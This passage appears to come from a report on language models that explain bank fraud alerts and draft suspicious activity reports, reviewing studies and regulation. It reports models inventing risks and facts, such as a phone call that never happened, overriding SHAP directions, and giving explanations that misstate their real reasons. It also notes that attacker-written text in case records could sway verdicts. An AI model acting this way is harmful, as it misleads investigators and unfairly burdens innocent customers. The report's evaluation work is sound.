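Research on documents that contradict a model's training may help explain why models so readily override SHAP tables. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. In one, researchers only replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47 percent of the time. In the other, researchers wrote a fluent passage supporting the wrong answer, and models accepted it about 96 percent of the time. A row in a SHAP table contains only a number and a sign, with no explanation for a surprising direction. Adding a sentence that explains why the classifier treats the feature this way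 might therefore make models less likely to reverse the direction, though GPT-4o mini's failure with the loan data suggests that extra context won't help every model.

At OCBC, customer age could cause this kind of error. Zhang and colleagues report that their classifier tends to give older customers higher scores. If a language model associates money mules with young people, it may describe a 20-year-old's age as a red flag even though it lowered the score. The OCBC team reports no such case. A bank could look for such errors by collecting alerts in which age has a negative SHAP value and checking how the narratives describe age.

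### When the features do not support the decision

In the other mechanism, the model invents a reason because the features it received don't support the outcome. Such mismatches were common in the student data, where the three largest SHAP values all pushed towards passing for 33 percent of the students sent to remedial classes.

A student can receive an adverse decision even when the favourable SHAP values outweigh the unfavourable ones, because SHAP values measure the distance from the classifier's average output, whereas the decision depends on a threshold. To obtain enough adverse decisions, the researchers set the threshold for students at a 10 percent risk of failing. Suppose the average output is 30 percent and a particular student's is 15 percent. The contributions then add up to minus 15 percentage points, but the student is still above the threshold. An accurate narrative would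 explain that the student is doing better than average and that the strict threshold accounts for the decision.

Ministral 14B and Mistral Large turned the favourable features into risks instead. They told students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". For the Saudi employees, GPT-4o mini replaced an employee's actual value with the most common value among employees who had received a favourable decision, then based its explanation on the replacement. It told employees with job offers from other companies that they had received few, and that this "might suggest a lack of confidence in your current role". An analyst could catch an altered fact like this by checking the record. The remark about past challenges is harder to refute because it mentions no particular event.

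*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) provides indirect support for this mechanism from a different task. The study asked language models to compare two summaries of a document and explain their ranking. It kept the summaries unchanged but varied their labels, for instance by swapping the labels that identified which summary came from a language model and which from an older program. The explanations shifted towards the labels, even though the labels were not evidence of quality. The labels had much less influence when the models had to write down their evidence before ranking the summaries and could not revise it later.

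Language models are probably prone to the same error when they explain alerts, although this is an inference from these studies and not a finding about banks. The model is given the customer's high score before it writes about any feature, and its task is to explain that score. Van den Bulck and colleagues asked for the direction of each feature, favourable or not, but OCBC's printed instructions cover only suspicious patterns and red flags. Ideas about mules can also be used to justify a high score in almost any case, since both a burst of payments and a quiet account can fit a known pattern.

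How often the problem arises will depend on the bank's threshold. OCBC sends analysts only cases above 0.8, and a customer is unlikely to reach that score unless several features raised it. The narrative will usually include some real grounds for suspicion, and the main danger is that the model adds one or two features that are favourable to the customer. A bank that lowers its threshold to miss fewer criminals will get more alerts with weak support. Many of the additional customers will be innocent, and an invented reason is most harmful to them.

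The remedy that worked for the summaries might also work here. A bank could have the language model describe the direction of each feature first, and show it the customer's score only after the program has saved those descriptions. The final narrative would then have to match them.

### Why some groups receive more errors

The November study was designed mainly to compare social groups, so Van den Bulck and colleagues generated the narratives in three versions: with the protected attributes in the prompt, without them, and with one of them swapped (for example, a woman's profile labelled "male"). If a label causes an error, swapping it should change the result.

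The error about work experience was more common for younger employees because of their work histories rather than their age label. GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 34 percent of employees aged 21 to 30, compared with 67 percent of older ones. When the researchers labelled the young employees as older, it was right for 32 percent. In the younger group, 69 percent had one to five years of experience, the value that GPT-4o mini misread, compared with 16 percent of the older group. Women were also more likely than men to have that much experience (53 percent compared with 26 percent), and the direction was correct for 37 percent of women and 70 percent of men.

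With the loans, GPT-4o mini similarly tended to name the checking account as the most important feature, regardless of the SHAP values. The checking account was in fact the top feature for 57 percent of the men but only 38 percent of the women. As a result, the narratives identified the top feature correctly for 90 percent of the men and 65 percent of the women.

Invented reasons also affected groups unequally. Students in poor health were more likely than others to have three favourable features (44 percent against 25), which leads models to invent risks. With all protected attributes hidden, Ministral 14B's sign accuracy was 56 percent for students in poor health and 75 percent for the rest.

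A model can apply the same rule to everyone and still misinform some groups far more often. At a bank, students or recent immigrants might share unusual but harmless patterns, such as a new account or frequent payments abroad. If a language model misinterprets one of these patterns, the whole group will receive worse explanations, even if the model has no data on age or nationality.

The researchers found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness between groups or between versions of the prompt. Not all of them put women or young people at a disadvantage, and six have no clear explanation. None occurred in Claude or GPT-4.1, which made too few errors for a significant difference to appear.

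Withholding the protected attributes did not solve the problem, and it made GPT-4o mini less accurate. The model's value accuracy fell from 96 to 84 percent for women and from 95 to 82 percent for employees aged 21 to 30, mainly because it replaced true values with typical ones more often. Ministral 14B's sign accuracy for young employees instead rose from 69 to 81 percent, so a bank can't know in advance whether withholding the attributes will make its own model more or less accurate.

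Withholding the attributes did mostly remove other differences in what the narratives mentioned and in their tone. Even Claude showed such differences. It assured 38 percent of non-white law school applicants, but only 12 percent of white ones, that race and gender had played no role in the decision. Even a harmless-seeming assurance takes up space in a 250-word text. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 15 percent of the features outside the top three when race was visible, and 28 percent when it was hidden. GPT-4o mini brought up students' health almost only when it was poor. In nearly half of those cases, the model claimed that health had affected the outcome, although it had been told in the prompt that the classifier had not used it.

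OCBC could follow this advice only in part. Its classifier does not use gender or ethnicity, so the bank can leave them out of the prompt without losing any of the reasons for a score. But age is the classifier's most influential feature, so if the bank hid a customer's age from the language model, the narrative might omit the main reason for the alert.

### Newer models and models that a bank can host

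The results for Claude and GPT-4.1 show that language models can avoid most plausible falsehoods, and Van den Bulck and colleagues expect faithfulness to keep improving. GPT-4o mini had the lowest sign accuracy, perhaps partly because it dates from July 2024. But Ministral 14B reversed four times as many signs as GPT-4.1, even though it came out eight months later, in December 2025. Its small size probably matters more than its date.

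He and Martens tested other models on a similar task, with four features per narrative. In uncorrected first drafts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 98 percent of the signs right, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which has open weights, got 97 percent. DeepSeek also had the best rank accuracy, at 98 percent. Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller open model, got 92 percent of the signs right, but its rank accuracy was only 69 percent.

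Newer models may be more likely to override the reasons they are given. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models news passages containing a planted false answer and asked about events that had happened before the models' training data ended. When the prompt allowed the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, GPT-4.1 mini repeated the false answer 82 percent of the time and the newer GPT-5.1 did so 43 percent of the time. That is an improvement for someone asking about the news, but the same reliance on prior knowledge would be a fault in a narrative, where the model's task is to report the SHAP table even if it seems wrong.

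The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from the passage or decline to answer, it repeated the false answer 75 percent of the time. A bank's prompt could state that the SHAP table takes precedence over general knowledge. The prompt in the November study contains no such rule, and adding one might have easily prevented some of the sign errors. News passages are quite different from SHAP tables, though, so a bank would have to test the rule on its own narratives.

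Banks that run models on their own machines may not benefit from the best new ones. The higher price would hardly deter them, since the text of narratives for OCBC's 302 monthly alerts would cost about a dollar at Claude's rate. But using Claude would mean sending customers' data to another company, which OCBC avoids by hosting its model itself. Van den Bulck and colleagues warn that institutions may have to choose between privacy and faithful explanations.

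The evidence for this choice is weaker than it appears, because GPT-4o mini cannot be downloaded, which leaves Ministral 14B as the only small model in the study that a bank could host. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp can also be downloaded, but each has more than 600 billion parameters, several times too many for the single processor that OCBC uses. A bank with more hardware could run them and keep its data in-house.

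None of these studies tested gpt-oss-120b, the model OCBC chose, which is between these extremes in size. The bank could test the model on its past alerts. It would need to select alerts in which some of the ten largest SHAP values are negative, include customers whom analysts cleared, and count how often the narrative lists a favourable feature as a red flag.

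## When the language model scores the case and explains itself

A program can compare a narrative with a classifier's SHAP values, but some systems have no classifier. In those systems, a language model reads the customer's record, judges how suspicious it is and then gives its own reasons. It might give the invented customer a 55 percent probability of being a mule and write that the 41 senders were the main reason. An analyst can confirm that there were 41 senders, but no table lists how much they contributed to the 55 percent.

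Even when the same model scores a transaction and explains the score, nothing guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the score, because the model generates both as text. Training may not fix this. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a model whose training rewards depend on whether its answer matches the transaction's true label. A correct answer can earn that reward even if the reasons are wrong.

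Two studies by overlapping teams tried to supply the missing table by computing SHAP values for the language models themselves. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) did this for loans, and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) added company bankruptcies and professional licences.

### SHAP values for a prompted model

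A program sends the language model a list of feature names and values, and the model returns a probability. The program then sends altered versions of the list and records how the probability changes. Suppose the model returns 5 percent when all four of the invented customer's features have typical values. The program restores the real values one at a time. The inflows raise the probability to 15 percent, the 41 senders raise it to 45, the new account raises it to 60, and the nine-year relationship lowers it to 55. The contributions are +10, +30, +15 and −5 points, which add up to the 50-point difference between the first probability and the last. The program repeats this in other orders and averages each feature's contributions.

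AlMarri and colleagues used four random orders and five sets of typical values. For a loan with 21 features, they estimate 440 calls to the model (4 × 22 × 5). They explained 250 cases per dataset, which comes to about 1.3 million calls across the three datasets and four models in the larger study. With OCBC's 280 features, the same formula gives 5,620 calls for a single alert.

A language model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. In the example, the program uses the answer of 45 percent twice, as the end of one step and the start of the next. If it queries the model again for the second use and gets 50, the new account's contribution shrinks to +10, and the total is 45 points instead of 50. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, prove that repeated queries can make the total wrong in this way, and that storing and reusing the first answer prevents this. The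 stored answer is still one random draw, so the contributions can add up correctly even if each is somewhat wrong.

### Stated reasons and SHAP values

The larger study tested four small open-weight models on 7,027 Polish companies, 79,206 loans and 23,001 finance professionals in Hong Kong. The models had no training on these data and were poor at predicting which companies would go bankrupt, which borrowers would repay and which professionals' licences would lapse. The table gives their average ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5, and Llama and Qwen scored below that on the licences. In the loan study, the best language model reached 0.67 and a LightGBM classifier 0.73.

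The researchers also asked each model to say whether a feature's impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative, and to explain briefly. They compared the answer with the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values, counting correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. Random answers would match about a third of the time.

| Model | Average ROC-AUC | Bankruptcy: matches | Loans: matches | Licences: matches | All features |
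|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.64 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 15 | 27 of 47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.53 | 6 of 20 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 15 | 21 of 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 4 of 20 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 16 of 47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.55 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 14 of 47 |

Guessing would produce about 16 matches in 47, so only Gemma did clearly better. Without the request for an explanation, average agreement was 2 to 8 percentage points lower. The mismatches affected even the most important features. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models responded to words in the feature names, such as "cash" or "profit".

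The test is less direct than it sounds, though, because the models saw only the name of a feature, with no record or decision to explain, and weren't asked about their own behaviour. A model could reasonably have answered with what it had learned about bankruptcies in general.

The word "positive" may also have lowered agreement. The prompt defined bankruptcy as the positive class, so a feature that makes bankruptcy less likely has a negative impact. But a model might call high profits "positive" because they are good for a company. For loans, the positive class was repayment, so both readings lead to the same answer. Agreement was higher for loans (25 of 48 answers) than for bankruptcies (29 of 80). The researchers could test this possible explanation by asking the model whether a higher value of a feature makes bankruptcy more likely.

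Correlation is also a crude summary of SHAP values. At OCBC, having either very few or very many accounts raises the score, and a feature like that could be classed as neutral despite its large influence. A feature with tiny SHAP values could also be classed as strongly positive.

The loan study offers less evidence about stated reasons than its conclusions suggest. AlMarri and colleagues discuss only two features for three models, and the stated direction matched the SHAP values in five of the six cases. In the sixth, Gemma described a high debt-to-income ratio as bad for repayment, although its SHAP values rose at high ratios. The models also wrote an explanation for each borrower. These explanations are the closest to what an analyst would read, but the study does not report how well they matched the SHAP values.

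The loan study shows that a bank can't replace the missing table with one from an ordinary classifier. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's predicted probability of repayment but lowered it for all three language models, so a narrative based on LightGBM's table would have misstated how the rate affected the language models' predictions.

### What a mismatch proves

When a stated reason and a SHAP value disagree, the SHAP value may be wrong. The program computes SHAP values by running the model on altered records, some of which make no sense, such as a $35,000 loan with the monthly instalment of a much smaller one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the model's outputs for such unfamiliar combinations can distort the explanation of an ordinary case. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even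 exactly computed values can be nonzero for an irrelevant feature and zero for a relevant one.

*Shapley in Context* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It proves that one version of the method meets several conditions that make sense in finance, including some on the relative importance of features, and calls the method reliable for language models that read financial text. This is a good reason to use SHAP values as evidence, but not to treat them as the correct answer, because a method that meets these conditions can still mislead in cases they don't cover.

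Agreement between the explanation and the SHAP values can also be misleading. Almost any language model will generate text saying that heavy debts make repayment less likely. If its predictions also fit that pattern, the explanation will match the SHAP values, even if it only repeats general knowledge and would have been the same for a model that ignored debt.

### Explanations that help predict decisions

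Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations without SHAP values. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They collected decisions and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from tables about health, income, jobs and bank marketing. Five other models then saw a decision and predicted the decision on a similar case, usually one that differed in at most two features. They made 11 to 37 percent fewer errors when they also read the explanation, depending on which model gave it.

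Most of this benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge. The researchers replaced some explanations with ones that an unrelated model had written for the same decision. The replacements reduced errors by 28 to 33 percent, compared with 30 to 36 percent for the models' own explanations. So a model has a small advantage in explaining its own decisions, but another model given only the record and the decision can do almost as well.

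Some explanations misled the observers. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

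Models are less reliable when they have to be precise. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models for the smallest change to a record that would reverse their decision, and the change they named usually failed to reverse it. Training on accurate reports can help. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between loans, flats and other options using randomly chosen weights for their attributes. The correlation between the weights it reported and the weights it used was 0.54, and it rose to 0.74 after further training on examples of correct reports.

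A bank using a larger model would thus probably get better results than AlMarri and colleagues got from small ones. But even the better results are averages, and an analyst can't tell from a single explanation whether it is misleading.

### An agent that investigates card fraud

A language model can also gather the evidence itself. Shuster, Zaloof and colleagues (2025), in *FAA Framework*, built a "fraud analyst assistant" on GPT-4o that starts with nothing but the number of a suspicious card transaction. It works in steps, each with three phases:

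1. **Planning:** the model reviews the evidence so far and chooses a lead, such as the distance between the cardholder's home and the merchant.
2. **Gathering information:** it writes and runs code to search the transaction database or draw a chart, and a separate GPT-4o agent describes the chart.
3. **Analysis:** it interprets the result and decides whether it needs another step.

When the model stops, a report-writing agent lists the evidence from every step and then selects the most important findings. A "detective" agent reads these findings and decides whether the transaction is fraudulent.

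Shuster and colleagues describe investigations of 500 transactions, half of them fraudulent, from two synthetic datasets. (Their percentages fit 500 from each dataset better than 500 in total.) The detective caught 98 to 99 percent of the frauds, and about the same share of its fraud verdicts were correct. Real cases will probably be harder, since simulated fraud follows programmed patterns. The investigations took six to seven steps on average and used more than 200,000 tokens each. About a fifth of the steps contributed nothing useful to the verdict.

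Another language model scored each finding from 1 to 5 on how much it affected the level of suspicion, how relevant it was, how much it added and how well it fitted logically with the rest of the report. It rated all the findings as relevant and logically consistent, about 70 percent as having a strong effect on suspicion, and 65 to 76 percent as adding something new.

None of these four scales measures whether a finding is true. An invented purchase could be relevant, new and consistent with everything else in the report. The ratings also can't show whether a report missed evidence, because nobody had listed what each investigation should find. The best evidence that the findings were mostly accurate is indirect. The detective saw only the report, and its verdicts were nearly always right.

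A few words can determine a model's verdict, as researchers found by accident while preparing their data. Most merchants in one dataset had "fraud" in their names, and GPT-4o classified every transaction as fraudulent until the researchers removed the word. Gabani (2026) warns in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* that case records can contain text that an attacker controls. Suspects could therefore exploit this weakness deliberately, for instance through a payment reference.

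### Good evidence and actual reasons

Suppose the model had investigated one of those transactions before the researchers removed the word. It might have found that the purchase took place 800 kilometres from the cardholder's home and cost ten times the usual amount. Both findings could be correct, and together they would be good grounds for suspicion. But the model would have reached the same verdict from the merchant's name alone, so its report would give good evidence for the verdict but a false account of why the model reached it.

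Investigators who receive a SAR mainly need the case file, but the bank also needs to know why the model reached its verdict. One of the datasets includes cardholders' names and gender, and if either influenced the verdicts, the bank couldn't tell from a report about distances and amounts. It could treat a group of customers unfairly while every case file looked sound. To check for this, the bank would have to change or remove the names and gender and run the model again.

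The FAA framework's design limits this problem somewhat. Information that isn't in the report can't affect the detective directly, although it can affect which leads the system follows and which findings it keeps. The findings clearly matter as a whole, because GPT-4o recognised only 6 of 25 frauds when it had to classify single transactions without an investigation. But that result doesn't show which finding decided a particular case.

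*MARS* (2026), a system for analysing malware, goes further by using a fixed rule instead of the language model to calculate the final score. The model generates claims about a program, each with a category and a severity, and the rule calculates the score from them. Anyone who keeps the claims can repeat the calculation. A bank could score alerts in the same way, and analysts would again have a table that shows where the score came from. They would still have to check the claims against the customer's record, because the rule would score false claims the same way as true ones.

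## Drafting suspicious activity reports with a model as judge

When an analyst's findings support alerting the authorities, language models can also draft the suspicious activity report (SAR), although it contains many more facts than a triage narrative. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts SARs and uses another model to judge each draft before an investigator edits it.

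### What a report must contain

US banks file SARs under the Treasury regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. Its current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A bank must report transactions totaling at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that they involve criminal money or are designed to evade the reporting laws. It must also report transactions that are out of character for the customer if it knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. The invented customer's 41 incoming payments would probably fall under this second requirement.

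The bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one, or within 60 if it hasn't identified a suspect. It must keep a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years, and show the documents to investigators and bank examiners on request.

In its guidance on SAR quality, FFIEC asks banks to give the dates and amounts of individual transactions where possible, not just the total. The narrative should trace money from its source to its destination and explain why the activity is unusual compared with that of similar customers. "Six times the usual level" is enough for an analyst sorting alerts but would be too vague for a SAR. A good SAR about the invented customer might contain dozens of names, dates and amounts, and a language model could get any of them wrong.

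People also write poor SARs. The FFIEC complains that some banks file "incomplete, incorrect, or disorganized narratives", which can make further analysis impossible. FinCEN lists the narrative first among the parts of the form that banks should complete more carefully.

### Who answers for the text

The regulation places the duty to report on the bank and makes no exception for text that a program wrote. In Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (2024), lawyers at Jenner & Block conclude that a bank cannot shift its liability to the company that owns an AI tool. They base this on the general rules for outside suppliers, not on a rule about AI drafts. They also write that regulators expect compliance staff to decide whether to file.

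The filing procedure does not test whether a narrative is true. According to FinCEN's instructions, the person filing completes the form, clicks "Validate", signs with a personal PIN and submits it. Validation checks the format and whether any required fields are empty, so a narrative that describes an invented phone call would pass. If the bank later discovers a mistake, it can file the whole report again, with the corrections noted at the start of the narrative.

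The customer can't help check the report, because the bank must keep it secret from the person it describes, who would most easily recognise an invented conversation. The regulation also protects banks from being sued over what they report. But failing to report can be expensive. TD Bank had to pay about $3 billion in 2024, partly because it had wilfully failed to report $1.5 billion in transactions. Examiners can also fault a bank for poor narratives, but a bank has a stronger incentive to file a report than to check every sentence in it.

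### Generative AI in the guidance on models

US regulators have long advised banks on how to test and monitor their statistical models, and they revised this advice in April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and AI agents, including the models that write narratives, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) If a US bank copied OCBC's system, the guidance would apply to the classifier but not to the language model that explains its scores.

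The guidance is not binding even for the classifier, and regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. Banks still need controls for generative AI, which the guidance excludes. *SR 26-2 lands*, a commentary by the software vendor Roval AI, quotes a sentence from the guidance that leaves the choice of controls for excluded tools to each bank's own risk management.

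Supervisors have since paid more attention to these tools. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. The title is the US government's new term for AI. The framework recommends stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, regardless of how advanced the technology is.

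It isn't obvious how much control this implies for SARs. The OCC (2026) gives a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting as an example of lower risk. A SAR draft is internal until someone files it, but then it becomes the bank's official statement that a customer may have committed a crime. A bank would probably apply light controls if it classified the model by its drafting task, but strict ones if it considered that the text may be filed.

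Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework creates no new requirements and leaves banks' legal duties unchanged. It also describes two ideas that matter for SARs: a person can review and approve a model's output before the bank uses it, and monitoring may need to cover rare but harmful failures as well as average performance. For example, a model that invents a conversation in one of every hundred SARs could still have an excellent average score.

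By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises OCBC, proposed AI risk guidelines in November 2025 that cover generative AI and AI agents as well as older kinds of model.

A pending US reform could encourage banks to use more AI against money laundering. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks concentrate their resources on higher-risk activity, and according to the law firm Paul Weiss, the proposal would count effective use of AI in a bank's favour. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported on the debate in late October, when the proposal was still not final. The consultancy K2 Integrity notes that the proposal does not cover changes to SAR requirements, so banks would be encouraged to automate more while their duties for each report stayed the same.

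### Invented conversations and payments

The simplest way to automate a suspicious activity report is to give a language model the case data and ask for a narrative. Naik and colleagues tried this with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent when the case was simple and the data were clean, but became unreliable when a case involved several suspects, more than one type of crime or a long transaction history.

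The models also invented interactions, transactions and notes, even when the prompt included an explicit instruction not to add anything. Investigators had to check and correct so much that the time saved in drafting was lost.

Suppose a model wrote this about the invented customer:

> Between 2 and 8 March, the customer received $18,450 in 41 payments. On 9 March, a branch employee phoned the customer, who could not explain the payments.

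The bank's record shows a total of $14,850, and nobody phoned the customer. The wrong amount is embarrassing, but the investigators would still learn that 41 people had paid in money over a week. The invented call is worse because it affects the grounds for the report. A bank has to report out-of-character transactions if it knows of no reasonable explanation for them, and the draft suggests that the customer was asked for one and couldn't give it. A real call might have turned up an explanation, such as a wedding.

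It is also harder to disprove. An analyst can add up the 41 payments in a few seconds, but to rule out a call they might have to search branch notes, call logs and emails. This may be why correcting the drafts took so long, although Naik and colleagues don't break down the time.

The paper doesn't report how many cases were tried or how many drafts contained invented facts. It says hallucination rates often exceed 20 to 30 percent, but that figure comes from other research on language models in general. GPT-4 and Claude 3 are also several generations old, and a newer model would probably invent less. Although the trial is good evidence that an instruction not to add facts can fail, it is weak evidence of how often that happens today.

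### Specialised agents and a judge

Co-Investigator AI divides the work among several programs, some of them language models and some of them older kinds of software:

1. **Preparing the data:** a program turns transactions, account details and customer information into structured summaries. Another finds names and other sensitive details and masks them before any text goes to an outside language model.
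2. **Identifying the crime:** tools search the case for warning signs, and classifiers built from decision trees estimate which types of crime it might involve, such as money mules, romance scams or the exploitation of elderly people.
3. **Investigating:** a planning agent chooses among seven specialised agents. These look for card and payment fraud, sudden bursts of payments, risky countries, suspicious messages, unusual locations, compromised accounts and patterns in customers' disputes. A further agent searches the news and sanctions lists.
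4. **Drafting:** a language model combines the findings into a narrative and sets out its reasoning. The system puts the masked details back so that investigators can check them.
5. **Judging:** the Compliance Validation Agent examines the draft and reports problems.
6. **Editing:** an investigator corrects the draft, and the system stores the corrections for later drafts.

The masking is there because of the secrecy rules. Lawyers warn in Law360 that a bank remains responsible for keeping SARs confidential when it lets a language model process the data.

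Dividing the task among agents should also reduce invented details, because a model has less to misread in a short list of findings than in years of raw transactions. But Naik and colleagues don't compare the two approaches on the same cases, so their paper can't show how many invented details the agents prevent.

### What the judge compares

The Compliance Validation Agent compares the amounts, date ranges, countries and customer identities in each draft with the data from the first stage. It uses fixed rules to look for places where the narrative differs from or omits the specialised agents' findings. A language model assesses whether the text is coherent and easy to understand. The agent also consults a store of regulations to check whether the draft contains the required elements.

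In the example, the comparison of amounts should catch the $18,450 if the judge adds up the same payments over the same dates. The invented call is harder to catch because, although it has a date, the transaction data contain nothing to compare it with. A coherence check won't help either, because a bank could plausibly call a customer about 41 unexpected payments, and the sentence makes the report read better.

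The judge could catch the call if it checked every statement in the draft for a source. Naik and colleagues write that it checks descriptions of a suspect's behaviour against the agents' analyses, which might achieve this. But they describe a search for "mismatches, discrepancies, or omissions", and the call is an addition. They don't explain whether the rules treat a statement with no counterpart in the data as a mismatch, though this is crucial to the system's main purpose.

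The judge would miss some errors because it relies on the same material as the drafting agent. If the agent for country risk confuses Georgia the country with Georgia the US state, the narrative may repeat the mistake, and the judge will find that the narrative matches the agent's conclusion. Checking the narrative against the original bank records would be a more independent test than checking it against another agent's conclusions. The paper doesn't name the models behind the drafting agent and the judge. If both use the same model, they may accept the same false claims.

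The system's memory could spread a mistake to later reports. The judge compares new drafts with approved narratives to keep them consistent. This would help when a customer's suspicious activity continues, since banks often file a follow-up report covering the next 90 days. But if the first report included an invented call, a follow-up draft that repeated it would match an approved narrative.

A draft can also pass every one of these comparisons and still describe nothing more than wedding gifts.

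### Six investigators' ratings

Naik and colleagues asked six experienced investigators at a large financial technology company to rate the drafts from 1 to 5. They published these averages, together with a percentage for each:

| What the investigators rated | Average (1–5) | Published percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the narrative | 3.52 | 70% |
| Efficiency gains | 3.06 | 61% |
| Analysis of transactions | 3.50 | 70% |
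| Unusual volume or speed of payments | 4.00 | 80% |
| Country risk | 3.80 | 76% |
| Suspicious messages | 4.00 | 80% |
| Unusual locations | 5.00 | 100% |
| Compromised accounts | 4.67 | 93% |
| Disputes and chargebacks | 4.50 | 90% |

Each percentage is the average divided by five. For efficiency, 3.06 / 5 = 0.612, or 61 percent. In their conclusion, Naik and colleagues write that the system saves investigators "significant time (around 61%)", although they did not time the work.

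They published no timings. A rating of 3.06 is almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so the investigators apparently thought the drafts helped moderately. Because the lowest possible rating is 1, the conversion would have given a time saving of 20 percent even if every investigator had found the drafts useless. Counting the lowest rating as zero would turn 3.06 into about 51.5 percent, which would be no better as a measure of time.

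The time saved would be fairly easy to measure. Naik and colleagues cite a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of preparing a SAR take between 25 and 315 minutes. They could have given investigators similar cases with and without a draft and timed them until the report was ready to file. If a report normally took two hours, a real saving of 61 percent would cut it to 47 minutes, including all checks and corrections. The ratings are compatible with a saving that large or one much smaller.

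The 100 percent for unusual locations has the same origin and means that every rating was a 5. Naik and colleagues interpret it as "perfect accuracy" in flagging geographic irregularities, but to calculate accuracy they would have needed to know how many cases contained an unusual location and how many of those the agent found. Investigators could give a 5 for a well-described anomaly without knowing that the agent had missed another.

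It is also unclear how many ratings there were, and the paper doesn't give the number of drafts. If the investigators gave whole numbers and the researchers took a simple average, a score of 3.06 requires at least 16 ratings, while 5.00 could come from a single rating.

The claim that drafts are "70% complete on average" comes from the completeness rating, not a count of the required elements. For some types of crime the figure rises to 87%. The rating is an opinion, and it doesn't show investigators where the gaps are. A draft that omitted one of the suspects would be much worse than one with several clumsy sentences, but both might get a 3 or a 4.

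The ratings are even less informative about invented facts. Investigators were supposed to rate accuracy, which Naik and colleagues define as how well the system "captured and structured key SAR elements". A draft with the fictitious phone call could score well by that definition, especially if the investigator had no reason to search the call logs. The investigators also rated no human-written reports or plainly prompted drafts for comparison, so the ratings don't support the paper's claim that the system is more accurate than traditional methods.

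A separate test compared drafts with reports that investigators had written. It used fixed rules to check details in the introduction, such as dates and amounts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to assess how closely the rest resembled the human version in meaning. This could have provided better evidence, but Naik and colleagues report only "consistently high-quality scores", without the numbers. Similarity is also an imperfect standard, because a draft could closely resemble the human version and still add a false sentence.

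### No catch rate for the judge

Naik and colleagues conclude that live validation "effectively ensures" that the system finds and resolves problems promptly. They don't publish how many errors the judge caught, how many it missed or how often it reported a problem in a correct draft. They also don't make clear whether the drafts that the investigators rated had already passed the judge.

The team could measure the catch rate by taking SARs that investigators had verified and planting errors in some of them, such as a wrong total, a swapped name or an invented call. It could count missed errors and false alarms separately for each type of error. An overall figure would not be enough, because a judge that caught every wrong amount but no invented calls could still score well if most of the planted errors were wrong amounts. Tests of model judges on other tasks can't supply the catch rate,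 because their results depend heavily on the kind of error.

Until such a test exists, a bank should probably use the judge to find some mistakes early, but have investigators check each draft as thoroughly as they would without it. That limits how much time the system can save. The plainly prompted drafts failed because they took too long to check, and a judge shortens the checking only if investigators can safely skip what it has approved.

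### Claims that reports have improved

In *Regulators say SARs reports written with LLMs are 'more accurate'*, O'Donoghue reports on a webinar where Avalon Ingram, an executive at the payments network SWIFT, described banks that use language models for SARs. Ingram said regulators are "applauding the quality of those reports" and find the information more accurate and the context better.

Despite its headline, the article doesn't quote or name any regulator. It also doesn't name any of the banks or give any figures. AML Intelligence, which published the article, hosted the webinar with IMTF, a company that sells compliance technology. Ingram's remarks are second-hand, though they may well be an honest account of conversations with banks.

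They could also be true without showing that the reports contain fewer false statements. A regulator who reads a SAR can immediately see whether it is well organised and answers the usual questions. Language models are good at both, and FFIEC's complaints suggest that many human authors are not. But the regulator would have to request the supporting documents, and find no trace of a phone call described in the report, to discover that it never took place. A fluent report with an invented detail may therefore seem more accurate than a clumsy one that is entirely true.

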